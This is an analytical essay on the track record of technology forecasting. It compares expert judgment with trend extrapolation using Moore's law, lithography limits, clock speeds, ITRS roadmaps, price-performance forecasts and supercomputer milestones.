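Albright argues that computing forecasts succeeded because capabilities were already rising and costs falling steadily in 1967, so forecasters could see where things were going. Kott and Perconti's results fit this explanation. The forecasts they assessed about sensing, command and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Part of the gap arises because some forecasts contradicted each other, so they could not all be right. One source predicted an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, while another predicted that no ground or air platform would have one, and the list has a similar contradiction over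 lasers. Both contradictions are in the lowest-scoring category, which has only nine forecasts.

Fye and colleagues also found computing easier to predict, but the agreement among the three audits only weakly supports Albright's explanation. All three compare computing with other fields, which differ from it in more than their trends. For example, predicting the spread of a working technology may be easier than predicting an invention. Two of the highest-rated forecasts from 1967 predicted pervasive business use of computers and multiple applications for lasers, and both computers and lasers already existed. Two of the lowest-rated were about human hibernation, which nobody had achieved.

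Forecasts outside computing would provide a better test. The 2018 audit includes two NASA documents from the 1970s about space. The one based on quantitative trends got 19 of 28 forecasts right (68%), and the one based on qualitative trends got 15 of 37 right (41%). This favors quantitative trends, though the sample is small. But United Nations projections of urban and rural population, also based on quantitative trends, were right only 43% of the time, and the UN's food agency got only two of ten forecasts right.

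A clear trend can also be about to end. Aircraft had been getting faster for six decades when Kahn and Wiener published their forecasts. In October 1967 the X-15 rocket plane set a speed record for crewed aircraft that still stands.

A trend may continue without producing the event that was forecast from it. The futurist Ray Kurzweil is known for extending exponential trends in computing, but Luu, in *futurist predictions*, graded his predictions as 7% accurate, partly because of "optimistic 'rounding up' of facts". Kurzweil's own count was 78% exactly right, according to AndyHinesight, though perhaps for a different set of predictions. Albright's explanation therefore seems right only for events that depend mostly on cheaper, better computers, as pervasive business use did. A good forecast of computing power is much less useful for predicting events that also require an invention or a change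 in how people live.

### Political experts against simple rules

Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) is the best-known evidence that simple extrapolation beats experts. Tetlock collected about 28,000 predictions from 284 experts. A typical question asked whether a country's defense spending, as a share of its budget, would rise, fall or stay about the same. Because the answers covered every possibility, Tetlock could score experts, random guesses and mechanical rules on the same questions. The average expert did slightly worse than rules that predicted more of the same, according to *Some historical evaluations of forecasting*. Experts who drew on many kinds of evidence and doubted themselves sometimes beat the rules, but not by much. Experts who applied one big idea to everything did worse than both the rules and random guessing.

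The result may not carry over to computing. In politics, "more of the same" often means that little changes, which is usually correct over the one to five years that most of the scored questions covered. In computing it means continued exponential growth. The direction is seldom in doubt, so forecasts from both the rule and experts have to get the rate right. Chip engineers may also know things that past data don't show, such as next year's product plans, and they can partly control the outcome, whereas political scientists have little influence over who wins an election.

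Even within politics, expertise helps more with some questions than with others. Some of Tetlock's questions ran for 25 years, to 2022. On these, specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023, *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*). Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the samples were small and the forecasters rushed.

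### Different methods, different questions

Each document in the technology audits used its own method on its own questions, whereas Tetlock's experts and rules answered the same questions. The UN projected populations from long records, while Gordon and Helmer's experts had to predict when developments like "general immunization" against bacteria and viruses would arrive. Among the documents that used quantitative trends, success rates ranged from 20% to 68%, a wider spread than between the best and worst methods in the table. Mullins tried to predict accuracy from combinations of method, subject, horizon and origin, but no combination worked.

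Experts also tend to be asked the questions that have no data series, which are often harder. Suppose that any method succeeds on half of the questions with a long data series and a sixth of those without one. If trend forecasters answer only the first kind and experts only the second, an audit will find success rates of 50% and 17%, even though the two groups are equally skilled. These rates are almost exactly the figures for quantitative trends and expert sourcing in 2018.

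The audits also leave out whatever nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti consider this perhaps the most serious limitation of their study, since an army can suffer as much from a weapon it failed to foresee as from a wrong forecast. The omission could favor either expert judgment or trend extrapolation. Experts might foresee an invention that no one could infer from existing data, or they might miss a product that falling costs were about to make affordable. A fair comparison has to put the same questions to both methods before the answers are known, as organizers of recent AI forecasting tournaments have begun to do.

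## Transistor counts and the price of computation

Moore's forecast specifies a quantity, a number and a date, so it doesn't need the interpretation that the auditors had to do. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) predicted that in 1975 the cost per component would be lowest on chips with 65,000 components, up from about 50. A component is a transistor, resistor, diode or capacitor. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and packaging over more of them, but larger circuits also have more defects, so beyond some size the cost per component rises again.

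Moore's evidence was five points on a graph. He didn't name the devices they represented, but *Madeleine Moment Connects Moore's Law Artifacts* (Laws, 2019) uses a handwritten note to match them to products of Fairchild Semiconductor, where Moore ran the research laboratory. The table lists the devices Laws identified, with component counts from EEJournal's *Moore's Law and the Seven Devices*. The identification of the 1963 device is a best guess.

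| Year | Device | Components |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Single transistor | 1 |
| 1962 | Logic gate | 7 |
| 1963 | Half shift register | 18 |
| 1964 | Flip-flop | 34 |
| 1965 | Decade counter | 58 |

A least-squares line fitted to the logarithms of Moore's data has the count doubling every 1.0 years and reaching 64,000 in 1975. Excluding the single transistor, which isn't an integrated circuit, raises the 1975 figure to 68,000. The data supported Moore's forecast, although he was extrapolating ten years ahead from six years of data.

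In *Moore's Law at 40*, Moore (2006) recalled three of the forecasts that chip company executives made at a 1964 conference. Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments expected the industry to make 750 million logic gates a year in about a decade. Harry Knowles of Westinghouse expected 250,000 gates on one wafer, the disc of silicon that manufacturers cut into chips. Lester Hogan of Motorola expected a finished wafer to cost $10. Combined, these forecasts imply that the whole industry would need only 3,000 wafers a year, at a cost of $30,000. Moore had considered Haggerty the most perceptive and Knowles ridiculous. Knowles was right, Hogan was roughly right about the cost per unit of area after adjusting for inflation, and Haggerty's figure was far too low. Moore was relying on memory four decades later, but his account suggests that even an insider had trouble telling which expert to believe.

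The most complex chip Moore could cite in 1975 was an Intel memory with about 32,000 components, half the number forecast, which is an error of one doubling. A no-change forecast would have been off by nine doublings. But this comparison overstates the forecast's accuracy, because the chip used charge-coupled devices (CCDs), which never became a common form of computer memory. Ordinary memory chips of 1975 stored 4,096 bits with about 8,000 components, three doublings below the forecast.

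Ethan Mollick (2006), in *Establishing Moore's Law*, raises another objection, that Moore's later graphs have no points between 1965 and 1968. Mollick argues that chips from those years would have fallen below the line. Laws's evidence weakens this objection, because two more Fairchild chips, with 125 components in 1966 and about 264 in 1967, lie almost exactly on the line.

### The 1975 revision

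Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, replaced the fitted line with a simple mechanistic model. Yearly doubling implied that complexity had grown about 65,000-fold since 1959. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had raised density about 32-fold. Together these account for a factor of 640, and Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", such as removing wasted space between components. In a CCD memory the components already lay side by side, so he expected cleverness to contribute at most another factor of four. He expected the other two trends to continue and complexity to double about every two years.

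Moore later identified two mistakes in this forecast. Larger chips and finer lines accounted for 9.3 of the 16 doublings, enough to double complexity every 1.7 years, but Moore had rounded their share down to half. He had also predicted that the slowdown would not start until about 1980, because Intel had larger CCD memories nearly ready. "I knew too much," he wrote in 2006. Engineers then found that alpha particles from the packaging could erase stored bits. CCDs were especially vulnerable, so Intel never sold the larger memories and the slowdown started immediately.

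The table applies four growth rules to the 32,000-component chip of 1975 and compares the results with two later memory chips, counting two components per bit. These are the 64-kilobit chip of 1979 and the 64-megabit chip that Moore, in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995), expected in 1995 or 1996.

| Rule | 1979 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every year | 520,000 | 34 billion |
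| Moore's forecast: every year to 1980, then every two years | 520,000 | 190 million |
| Doubling every two years from 1975 | 130,000 | 34 million |
| Chip area and finer lines, without rounding | 165,000 | 105 million |
| Outcome | 130,000 | 130 million |

Extending the previous decade's trend would have produced a forecast four times too high for 1979 and about 250 times too high for 1995. Moore's forecast was just as far off for 1979, and did well for 1995 only because its two errors roughly canceled. The model without either error is close in both years. Moore said in 1995, with the benefit of hindsight, that this was the line to draw.

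Extrapolating the parts of such a model can go badly wrong. Moore also wrote in 1975 that wafers had grown about as fast as chips and could be expected to continue doing so. A colleague pointed out that this implied 57-inch wafers by 2000, but the largest today are about 12 inches across.

### Predictions that the trend would end

Experts were predicting limits before Moore published anything. Wallmark and Marcus (1962), in *Minimum Size and Maximum Packing Density of Nonredundant Semiconductor Devices*, derived an "absolute lower limit" to device size from heat, cosmic rays, the resolution of manufacturing and random variation in impurities. These were real problems, and a related kind of radiation did ruin CCD memories. But the limit applied only to devices without redundancy, and engineers can add spare bits to a memory so that it corrects errors.

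In 1972 Bruce Hoeneisen and Carver Mead calculated in *Fundamental limitations in microelectronics* that the smallest workable transistor would be about ten times shorter than the smallest then in production. One of the main obstacles was electrical breakdown of the thin insulating layer inside the transistor. Manufacturers made transistors shorter than the predicted minimum in the 1990s, but the insulator did become a problem by the mid-2000s, when the silicon dioxide layer was only a couple of molecules thick and current leaked through it. Intel then developed a different insulating material that cut the leakage more than a hundredfold, which showed that the limit was specific to silicon dioxide.

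The best-documented false limit concerns optical lithography, which prints circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The smallest feature a machine can print is

resolution = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture,

where the numerical aperture is a measure of lens size and k depends on the rest of the process. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, reconstructed how experts used this formula in the late 1970s. They took 0.24 micrometers as the shortest practical wavelength, 1 as the value of k and 0.167 as the largest aperture, which gave a limit of 1.44 micrometers. They expected X-rays or electron beams to replace light before 1990, and IBM spent over a billion dollars on X-ray lithography.

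The formula was right, but the experts had treated current practice as a constant of nature. A larger aperture makes the depth of focus shallower:

depth of focus = 0.5 × wavelength ÷ (numerical aperture)².

Chipmakers wanted a depth of focus three times the resolution. With k = 1, that requires an aperture of no more than 0.5 ÷ 3, or 0.167. As they became better at controlling focus, they could accept a depth of focus equal to the resolution, which allows an aperture of 0.5. Nikon and Canon designed much larger lenses, and better light-sensitive coatings helped reduce k to 0.5 in research settings. With k and the aperture both at 0.5, the resolution limit falls to 0.24 micrometers, a sixth of the original.

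By 1994 experts had lowered their estimate of the limit to about 0.2 micrometers. Moore wrote the next year that conventional optics could not print features smaller than 0.18 micrometers, though he admitted that some people had said the same about one micrometer. Manufacturers eventually printed features of about 0.04 micrometers with ultraviolet light, then in 2019 began using a much shorter wavelength for the finest layers. The wavelength of light did prove to be a limit, but some thirty years later than first predicted.

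Moore's larger worry in 1995 was cost. A typical production machine had cost $12,000 in 1968 and would soon cost $12 million. Sales couldn't keep up with costs forever, because if they kept growing at the same rate, semiconductors would make up 10% of the world economy by about 2025 and all of it by mid-century. Their actual share in 2025 was under 1%. Moore concluded that money would increasingly determine how fast chips improved. This prediction has held up well, and only three companies still compete to make the most advanced logic chips.

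Later predictions came closer to the date of the slowdown. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A Law of Continuing Returns* (2005), about every ten years Moore predicted that the law would last about another ten. In its 2010 roadmap, the industry predicted that doubling would slow to every three years after 2013, according to the archived encyclopedia entry *Moore's law*. Computerworld reported a 2013 talk in which Robert Colwell of DARPA, the US military's research agency, predicted that the law would end in 2020 at the earliest, or perhaps 2022, at a chip generation called 7 nanometers. Manufacturers have since moved on to generations called 5, 3 and 2 nanometers. But the regular two-year pace ended in 2014, well before Colwell's date, so the roadmap forecast the pace better.

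### How far progress has slowed

Manufacturers still raise transistor density by printing finer lines, but progress has slowed. *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2017) found that the time between Intel's manufacturing generations had grown from two years to nearly four. Each generation used to double density, but the manufacturer TSMC says its 2-nanometer process, in volume production since late 2025, is about 15% denser than the previous one. Chip area has also stopped growing, because lithography machines can expose only about 26 by 33 millimeters at a time. SemiAnalysis' *A Century of Moore's Law* says chips reached that practical limit around 2020, after which designers began to build upward.

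Doubling every two years from 32,000 components in 1975 would have given 1.1 trillion in 2025. The largest processor chips had about 100 billion transistors, so the extrapolation was 3.4 doublings too high. The average doubling time was about 2.3 years, but recent growth has been slower. Nvidia's largest chip had 54 billion transistors in 2020 and 104 billion in 2024, a doubling time of just over four years.

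Other ways of counting show much less of a slowdown. Nvidia now joins two large chips in one package, and its packages went from 80 billion transistors in 2022 to 336 billion in 2026, still doubling about every two years. The largest flash memory chips have roughly 550 billion storage cells in hundreds of layers, only one doubling below the fifty-year extrapolation. But a package with twice as much silicon costs roughly twice as much to make, so joining chips barely lowers the cost per transistor. Moore's original argument was about that cost. Flamm estimates that new generations had reduced it by 20 to 30% a year.

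### Did the roadmaps make the forecast come true?

"Moore's Law is not a law; it is an act of will," according to Semiconductor Digest's *Using learning curve theory to redefine Moore's Law* (2003). A new generation of chips needs new lenses, light sources, chemicals and software from many companies, and a company that is ready three years before the others gains little. A shared timetable solves this problem. In a 2004 talk, Robert Doering of Texas Instruments described the industry's roadmap as a rolling 15-year extrapolation of hundreds of trends, with colors to show how risky each was. Suppliers could see from it what to have ready and when.

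There is good evidence that this changed the pace. Sematech, a US research consortium, sponsored the roadmap in the early 1990s partly to speed up the industry. Flamm credits that coordination with shortening the interval between generations from three years to two. Moore agreed that awareness of the trend had accelerated it, as companies tried to get ahead of competitors. Someone who extended the three-year interval from 1995 would have expected six new generations by 2014. Intel introduced nine, so the forecast density would have been about an eighth of the actual density.

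The first decade is much harder to explain this way. The industry had no roadmap, and Moore told Mollick that nobody was probably planning a business around the forecast even after the 1975 speech. Mollick attributes much of the steady pace around 1980 to competition from Japan. American companies ran into delays with the 64-kilobit memory chip. In earlier years, such delays would have postponed the whole generation of chips, but Japanese companies released theirs on time, nearly two years ahead of most American rivals.

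The roadmaps did not always come true either. The 1994 edition forecast 70-nanometer features and 64-gigabit memory chips for 2010. Manufacturers reached that feature size several years early, but the largest memory chips of 2010 held about 4 gigabits, a sixteenth of the forecast. Companies could coordinate on transistor size, but that did not create customers for enormous memory chips. They had also planned to move to larger wafers around 2012, but never did.

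Moore's forecast counts as a success, because anyone who relied on it would have been right. The decade to 1975 is the cleanest test of extrapolation itself, because the industry had not yet begun any formal coordination, but it is only one test. Later successes are better evidence of what happens when an industry has the money and incentive to keep a trend going than of how well extrapolation works.

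### What $1,000 buys

Price-performance has a longer record than transistor counts. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), by the economist William Nordhaus, puts manual calculation, mechanical calculators and electronic computers on one scale. It estimates that performance has improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since manual computing, depending on the measure. The series has a structural break around the Second World War, when growth became much faster, so a curve fitted to the earlier data would have missed most of the later progress.

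Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec extended similar curves until they reached the estimated computing power of a human brain. Moravec estimated how much computing would do the work of the retina, then scaled that up to the whole brain. In *Mind Children* (1988), he put the brain's power at 10 trillion (10¹³) operations a second and expected a $1,000 computer to reach that by 2030. In a 1998 paper, he raised the estimate to 10¹⁴ and predicted cheap machines of that power in the 2020s. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil expected about $1,000 to buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second by about 2020. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he lowered the figure to 10¹⁶ for about the same date.

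The table scores these forecasts using graphics processors (GPUs), which offer the most arithmetic per dollar. It uses peak speed on 32-bit numbers, counting each addition or multiplication as one floating-point operation (FLOP), and list prices of up to $1,000, not adjusted for inflation.

| Forecast | Operations per second | Due | GPU speed (FLOP/s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | 2030 | 1.1 × 10¹³ in 2017 | 13 years early |
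| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | 2020s | 5.6 × 10¹³ in 2025 | Just over half, with time left |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2020 | 3 × 10¹³ in 2020 | About 700 times too high |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ | 2020 | 3 × 10¹³ in 2020 | About 300 times too high |

The 2025 figure is for Nvidia's RTX 5080, which launched at $999. Many AI programs use less precise numbers, and the same card can do about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 9 × 10¹⁴ with 4-bit numbers. The 16-bit figure is enough to meet Moravec's second forecast. Even the 4-bit figure is only one eleventh of Kurzweil's lower target, years after the date he gave for it. Adjusting for inflation since 1999 would roughly double what the money buys but would not change either conclusion.

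Moravec's score depends more on the choice of hardware. He counted general-purpose instructions, whereas a GPU reaches its peak only when it does thousands of similar calculations at once. A good desktop processor executes very roughly 3 × 10¹¹ instructions a second, about 300 times fewer than the 1998 forecast requires. A GPU seems the fairer comparison for a brain, which also does many things at once, but neither forecast specified a GPU.

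The two forecasts differ mainly because they assume different growth rates. In 1988 Moravec used growth of about 1,000-fold every twenty years, or a doubling every two years. Kurzweil's 1999 forecast assumed a doubling every year, or about 23 doublings from 1997 to 2020. GPUs achieved about 14 doublings from his starting point of 2 billion calculations a second. Kurzweil expected the rapid growth of the 1990s to continue and accelerate, but clock speeds stopped rising in the mid-2000s. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, in *Trends in GPU price-performance* (2022), found that FLOP/s per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years across 470 GPUs released from 2006 to 2021.

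That rate applies to a fixed number format. AI chips have improved faster than this partly by switching from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit, then 8-bit and 4-bit ones. A trend that mixes formats includes the gains from these switches, but few shorter formats remain.

Both forecasters were mainly interested in what the hardware would make possible. Moravec expected it to lead to humanlike robots, and Kurzweil expected a machine to pass for human in conversation by 2029. These predictions depend on software as well as hardware, and on how much computing a brain does. The two forecasters' estimates of the brain's computing range from 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, a difference of about 11 doublings. At one doubling every two years, even a perfect forecast of price-performance would leave the date when a $1,000 computer matches a brain uncertain by about 22 years.

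## Clock speeds and supercomputers

A processor's clock sets how fast it works, so most programs run faster at a higher clock speed. In the 1990s clock speeds doubled about every two years. Intel's fastest desktop chip ran at 2 gigahertz (GHz, billions of cycles a second) in 2001 and 3.8 GHz by the end of 2004, but the record was still only 5.8 GHz in 2022. Although growth in clock speeds slowed sharply after 2004, the fastest supercomputers stayed close to their own trend for about another decade.

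### Why shrinking stopped making chips faster

Transistors turn electricity into heat, so a chip with twice as many should run hotter. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM published rules for avoiding this, now known as Dennard scaling.

Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor k and lower its voltage by k as well. The current then falls by k, and so does the capacitance, which is the charge the transistor stores per volt. The time a transistor takes to switch is proportional to capacitance × voltage ÷ current. That falls by k, so the clock can run k times faster. The power it uses in switching is proportional to

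capacitance × voltage² × frequency,

which changes by a factor of (1/k) × (1/k²) × k = 1/k². But k² times as many transistors now fit in the same area, so power per area stays the same. Manufacturers could therefore keep adding smaller transistors without melting the chip, as Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) explains.

The table shows the same calculation with the voltage fixed. One generation of chips typically had k = 1.4, which doubles the number of transistors per unit area.

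| Quantity | Voltage falls by k | Voltage fixed | Voltage fixed, k = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 1/k | 1/k | 0.7 |
| Clock frequency | k | k | 1.4 |
| Power per transistor | 1/k² | 1 | 1 |
| Transistors per area | k² | k² | 2 |
| Power per area | 1 | k² | 2 |

If the voltage stays fixed, the heat from each square millimeter doubles every generation. Even if the clock speed also stays fixed, the heat still rises by a factor of k, or 40%, per generation.

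Voltage stopped falling because of leakage. A transistor switches on when the voltage on its control terminal passes a threshold. If the supply voltage falls, the threshold has to fall with it, or the transistor becomes slow. But a transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and this leakage rises about tenfold each time the threshold falls by 0.07 to 0.1 volts. That ratio depends mainly on temperature, so shrinking the transistor doesn't improve it. Dennard's team noted in 1974 that this behavior does not scale. The insulating material that Intel later developed blocked a different leak, through the insulator itself, so it didn't solve this problem.

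### What the roadmap forecast

The industry's roadmap, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), forecast clock speeds as well as transistor sizes. The table compares the forecasts in three editions with the speed of the fastest desktop chip Intel had released by each year, counting short bursts above the normal speed. The forecasts come from Design & Reuse for the 1999 edition, and from ITRS's *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001) and *Executive Summary* (2007). All speeds are in GHz.

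| Year | 1999 edition | 2001 edition | 2007 edition | Fastest Intel desktop chip so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 2.1 | 1.7 | | 2.0 |
| 2005 | 4.2 | 5.2 | | 3.8 |
| 2007 | | 6.7 | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| 2010 | | 11.5 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| 2016 | | 28.8 | 9.2 | 4.4 |
| 2022 | | | 14.3 | 5.8 |

The 2001 edition's forecast for 2016 was 2.7 doublings too high. Extending the trend of the 1990s would have been far worse. Doubling every two years from 2 GHz in 2001 gives about 360 GHz in 2016, which is 6.4 doublings too high. But the no-change forecast beat both, since 2 GHz was only 1.1 doublings too low. No-change also beat the 2007 edition, whose authors knew that clock speeds had stalled. Their forecast for 2022 was 1.3 doublings too high, whereas 3.8 GHz was 0.6 too low. (IBM's server chips ran somewhat faster than Intel's and reached 5.5 GHz in 2012, but counting them would not change the ranking.)

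Much of the 2001 edition's error came from its assumptions about voltage. It projected that high-performance chips would run at 0.7 volts by 2007 and 0.4 volts by 2016, but according to the 2007 edition, they needed 1.1 volts in 2007. Because power is proportional to the square of the voltage, a chip designed to use 190 watts at 0.7 volts would use about 470 watts at 1.1. The 2007 edition set a limit of about 200 watts per chip and cut the projected growth of clock speeds from 17% a year to 8%.

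The assumption lasted six years, although the first 90-nanometer chips had shown a problem with it in 2004. *CPU clock speed*, which compares the fastest chip made in each generation, lists a 3.46 GHz Pentium 4 for the previous generation. Intel's fastest 90-nanometer chip ran at 3.8 GHz, a gain of 10% instead of the expected 40%. In October 2004 Intel canceled a planned 4 GHz version. Yet the 2005 roadmap still projected that clock speeds would rise as fast as transistor speeds, at about 17% a year. *Chip Industry Entering New Era* (2005) reported that in July 2005 Doering described the draft as "significantly more aggressive" than earlier editions on several scaling parameters.

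Scoring the roadmap as a forecast is a little unfair, since it was also a plan for suppliers. Andrew Kahng of the University of California, San Diego, who chaired the roadmap's design group, listed "requirement" against "prediction" as one of the tensions in writing it (*ITRS-2001 Overview*, 2002). The 28.8 GHz figure was therefore partly a target. Setting a target had helped the industry coordinate on smaller transistors, but it could not change how leakage depends on voltage.

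Other people used the roadmap numbers as predictions anyway. Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* charts clock speeds from 1976 to 2016. According to the chart's source notes, *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, every point from 2001 onward is a roadmap forecast. A reader who took the chart for a record of past progress would have seen a smooth exponential continuing for another decade, with no sign that the last third of it was planned rather than measured.

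Intel was publicly optimistic too. In 2002 its chief technology officer, Patrick Gelsinger, said that the company was on track for 30 GHz chips by 2010. A handbook chapter, *Clocking Multi-GHz Systems*, written when the fastest chips ran at just over 3 GHz, predicted 10 GHz within five years. This was almost pure extrapolation, because the chapter gives a doubling time of three years, and at that rate 3.2 GHz becomes 10 GHz in just under five.

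### Who saw the break coming

Several people had made most of the argument by 2002. Gelsinger himself warned in 2001 that if power per area kept rising at its past rate, chips would run as hot as a nuclear reactor by about 2005 and a rocket nozzle by 2010. This extrapolation of heat instead of speed showed that the two trends could not both continue, but not which one would end. Gelsinger expected better design to limit the heat.

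Kahng's 2002 talk contains a more useful argument, which resembles Moore's 1975 analysis of transistor counts. Clock speeds had been doubling with each generation of chips, or "node." Faster transistors accounted for a factor of 1.4. The other 1.4 came from dividing the work into shorter steps, so that a signal passed through fewer transistors in each clock cycle. But designers can shorten the steps only so far, because a clock pulse needs at least six to eight times the delay of a simple reference circuit and each extra step adds some overhead. Kahng put the practical limit for a processor core at about 14 to 16 of these delays. Once designers reached that limit, only the factor of 1.4 from faster transistors would remain, so Kahng forecast "no more doubling of clock frequency at each node."

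Kahng was also worried about power. Designers were lowering the voltage by only 15% a generation instead of 30%. By the formula above, voltage squared then falls to 0.72 of its old value instead of half, so power per area rises by about 44% a generation even if clock speed rises by a factor of only 1.4. Kahng estimated that chips would need a 25-fold improvement in power management by 2016. The same talk shows the roadmap's planned threshold voltages falling from 0.19 volts in 2001 to 0.05 in 2007, with leakage rising a hundredfold.

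So the physics was in the roadmap group's own slides at least two years before clock speeds stalled. The slides also include a pessimistic scenario, from the roadmap's 2000 update, in which clock speeds rose only because transistors shrank. In that scenario, speeds started at 0.6 GHz in 1999 and doubled every four years until 2005, then every six years. This gives 3.4 GHz for 2011 and 4.8 GHz for 2014, and Intel's records in those years were 3.9 and 4.4 GHz. The scenario was closer than any official forecast in the table for those years, but this was partly luck. Its figure for 2005 was 1.7 GHz, less than half the actual speed, and its later growth was too fast, so the two errors canceled around 2012.

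The engineers had a decent reason to discount this limit. Earlier limits on chipmaking had repeatedly turned out to be limits of current practice, and people who expected them to hold had usually been wrong. This one was different because the leakage ratio follows from the physics of a switched-off transistor at ordinary temperatures, so engineers could not get around it by improving a lens or coating. A careful reader could have known that in 1974. Predicting when the limit would matter was harder, since that depended on how much heat customers would tolerate and how far designers could lower the voltage first.

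### From a teraflop to an exaflop

The TOP500 list, published twice a year since 1993, ranks the 500 fastest supercomputers by how quickly they solve a large system of linear equations. Its editors value it partly as a source of data on trends (Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing*, 2015).

ASCI Red, the first machine to reach a teraflop (10¹² FLOP/s), headed the list in June 1997. Roadrunner, the first to reach a petaflop (10¹⁵), headed it in June 2008. A thousandfold rise in eleven years means a doubling time of 1.1 years. Anyone who extended that line in 2008 would have predicted an exaflop (10¹⁸) for June 2019.

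Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, became the first exaflop machine on the list in May 2022, with 1.1 exaflops. The extrapolation had put this milestone three years too early. It predicted 6.4 exaflops for May 2022, which was too high by 2.5 doublings. The no-change forecast would have been off by ten doublings. Two Chinese machines reportedly passed an exaflop in 2021, but their operators did not submit them to the list. If they are counted, the extrapolation was about two years early.

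A forecaster who looked more closely at the trend could easily have done worse. Watson (2011), in *Challenges of Exascale Computing*, a talk from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, dates the first gigaflop (10⁹ FLOP/s) to 1985. The step to a teraflop took twelve years and the step to a petaflop, reached in 2008, took eleven, so progress seemed to be accelerating. A chart in Borkar (2013), *Exascale Computing*, labels the thousandfold steps 12, 11 and 10 years. A ten-year step from 2008 puts the first exaflop in 2018, which was a common expectation around 2010 and appears in a news report by Thibodeau, *U.S. building next wave of supercomputers*. The step actually took fourteen years.

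Signs of the slowdown appeared at the bottom of the list well before 2019. The editors pointed out in 2014 that the speed of the slowest machine on the list had grown by 90% a year until 2008 and by only 55% a year since. Most machines near the bottom belong to companies and universities, which can't raise their budgets as much as a government that wants the fastest computer. Progress at the top is also less steady, because a single purchase can set the record for several years. A forecaster tracking only the fastest machine would have seen 34 petaflops in June 2013, above the old trend line, and no clear shortfall until 2016 or later.

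The shortfall has since grown. In November 2025 the leading machine, El Capitan, ran at 1.8 exaflops, about one-thirtieth of what the trend line through 1997 and 2008 implies. This is now a clear structural break, about ten years after the one in clock speeds.

### How supercomputers outlasted the clock

The speed of a supercomputer is the number of processor cores × operations per core in each cycle × cycles per second, less some loss from coordinating the cores. The table shows how much each factor contributed to each of the two 1,000-fold increases in speed. It uses the list's core counts, in which each of the many small computing units on a GPU counts as one core.

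| Factor | ASCI Red (1997) to Roadrunner (2008) | Roadrunner (2008) to Frontier (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | × 16 | × 0.5 |
| Number of cores | × 17 | × 71 |
| Operations per core per cycle | × 3.6 | × 28 |
| Total | × 960 | × 1,070 |

In the first step, clock speeds rose from 200 MHz to 3.2 GHz, which accounted for four of the ten doublings. In the second step, they fell by almost half. Transistors kept shrinking, so more fit on each chip, and designers used the extra ones for more cores and for circuits that do many calculations per cycle.

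Slower clocks helped because a transistor that switches more slowly can run at a lower voltage, and power depends on the square of the voltage. Suppose a designer replaces one core with two that run at half the speed and 80% of the voltage. Together they do the same amount of work with 2 × 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.64 of the power. Kahng made this case for multiple cores in slides from 2002, and also predicted there that clock speeds would stop doubling. The work has to be divisible, as it usually is in scientific simulations, where each core can handle one region of the atmosphere or one part of an aircraft wing. A program that must finish each step before it starts the next gains almost nothing from extra cores, and progress for such programs slowed a great deal after 2004.

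Supercomputer builders could also spend more. Roadrunner drew 2.3 megawatts and Frontier drew 21. The thousandfold increase in performance between them combined a ninefold increase in power with a roughly 120-fold increase in computation per watt. Another ninefold increase in power will be hard to achieve, since a single machine would then draw about 190 megawatts.

Total performance kept to its trend because it had several causes, and builders could push harder on some when another failed. They had fewer ways to raise clock speed. This is a reason to expect broad measures to be safer to extrapolate than narrow ones. But the break after 2013 shows that substitution only delays a slowdown if all the causes depend on the same limited resource, in this case power.

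### Forecasts from power limits

In 2007 DARPA asked Peter Kogge of the University of Notre Dame to lead a study of what it would take to build an exaflop machine by 2015. The study, published in 2008, is a good example of a mechanistic model, and it began with energy. An exaflop machine does 10¹⁸ operations a second, so each picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) that an operation uses adds one megawatt to the power the machine needs. At Roadrunner's efficiency, an exaflop machine would have needed about 2,300 megawatts, the output of two large nuclear reactors, while the usual target was 20 megawatts.

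Moving data takes more power than calculating with it. A table from the HPC User Forum, based on a 2010 article, puts the power use of a conventional exaflop design at 62.5 megawatts for the processors, 125 for memory and 24 for the links between them, or about 210 in all.

Kogge's group worked out three trial designs, which Kogge (2009) presented the following year. Two developed existing kinds of machine. The third was new, with hundreds of simple cores on each chip, and even that needed about 68 megawatts. The group concluded that an exaflop could not be reached within 20 megawatts by 2015 without new technology. In IEEE Spectrum (2011), Kogge expected supercomputers to advance much more slowly than they had in the past.

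The study correctly predicted that DARPA's 2015 target would be missed, as the fastest machine that year was still thirty times too slow. This was a weak test, because DARPA's date was four years ahead of the trend and simple extrapolation also implied failure, with a forecast of only about 80 petaflops for mid-2015. The study's advantage was that it identified what would hold progress back. However, it was too pessimistic about efficiency in the longer run. Frontier needed only 19 megawatts per exaflop, less than a third of what the best trial design required.

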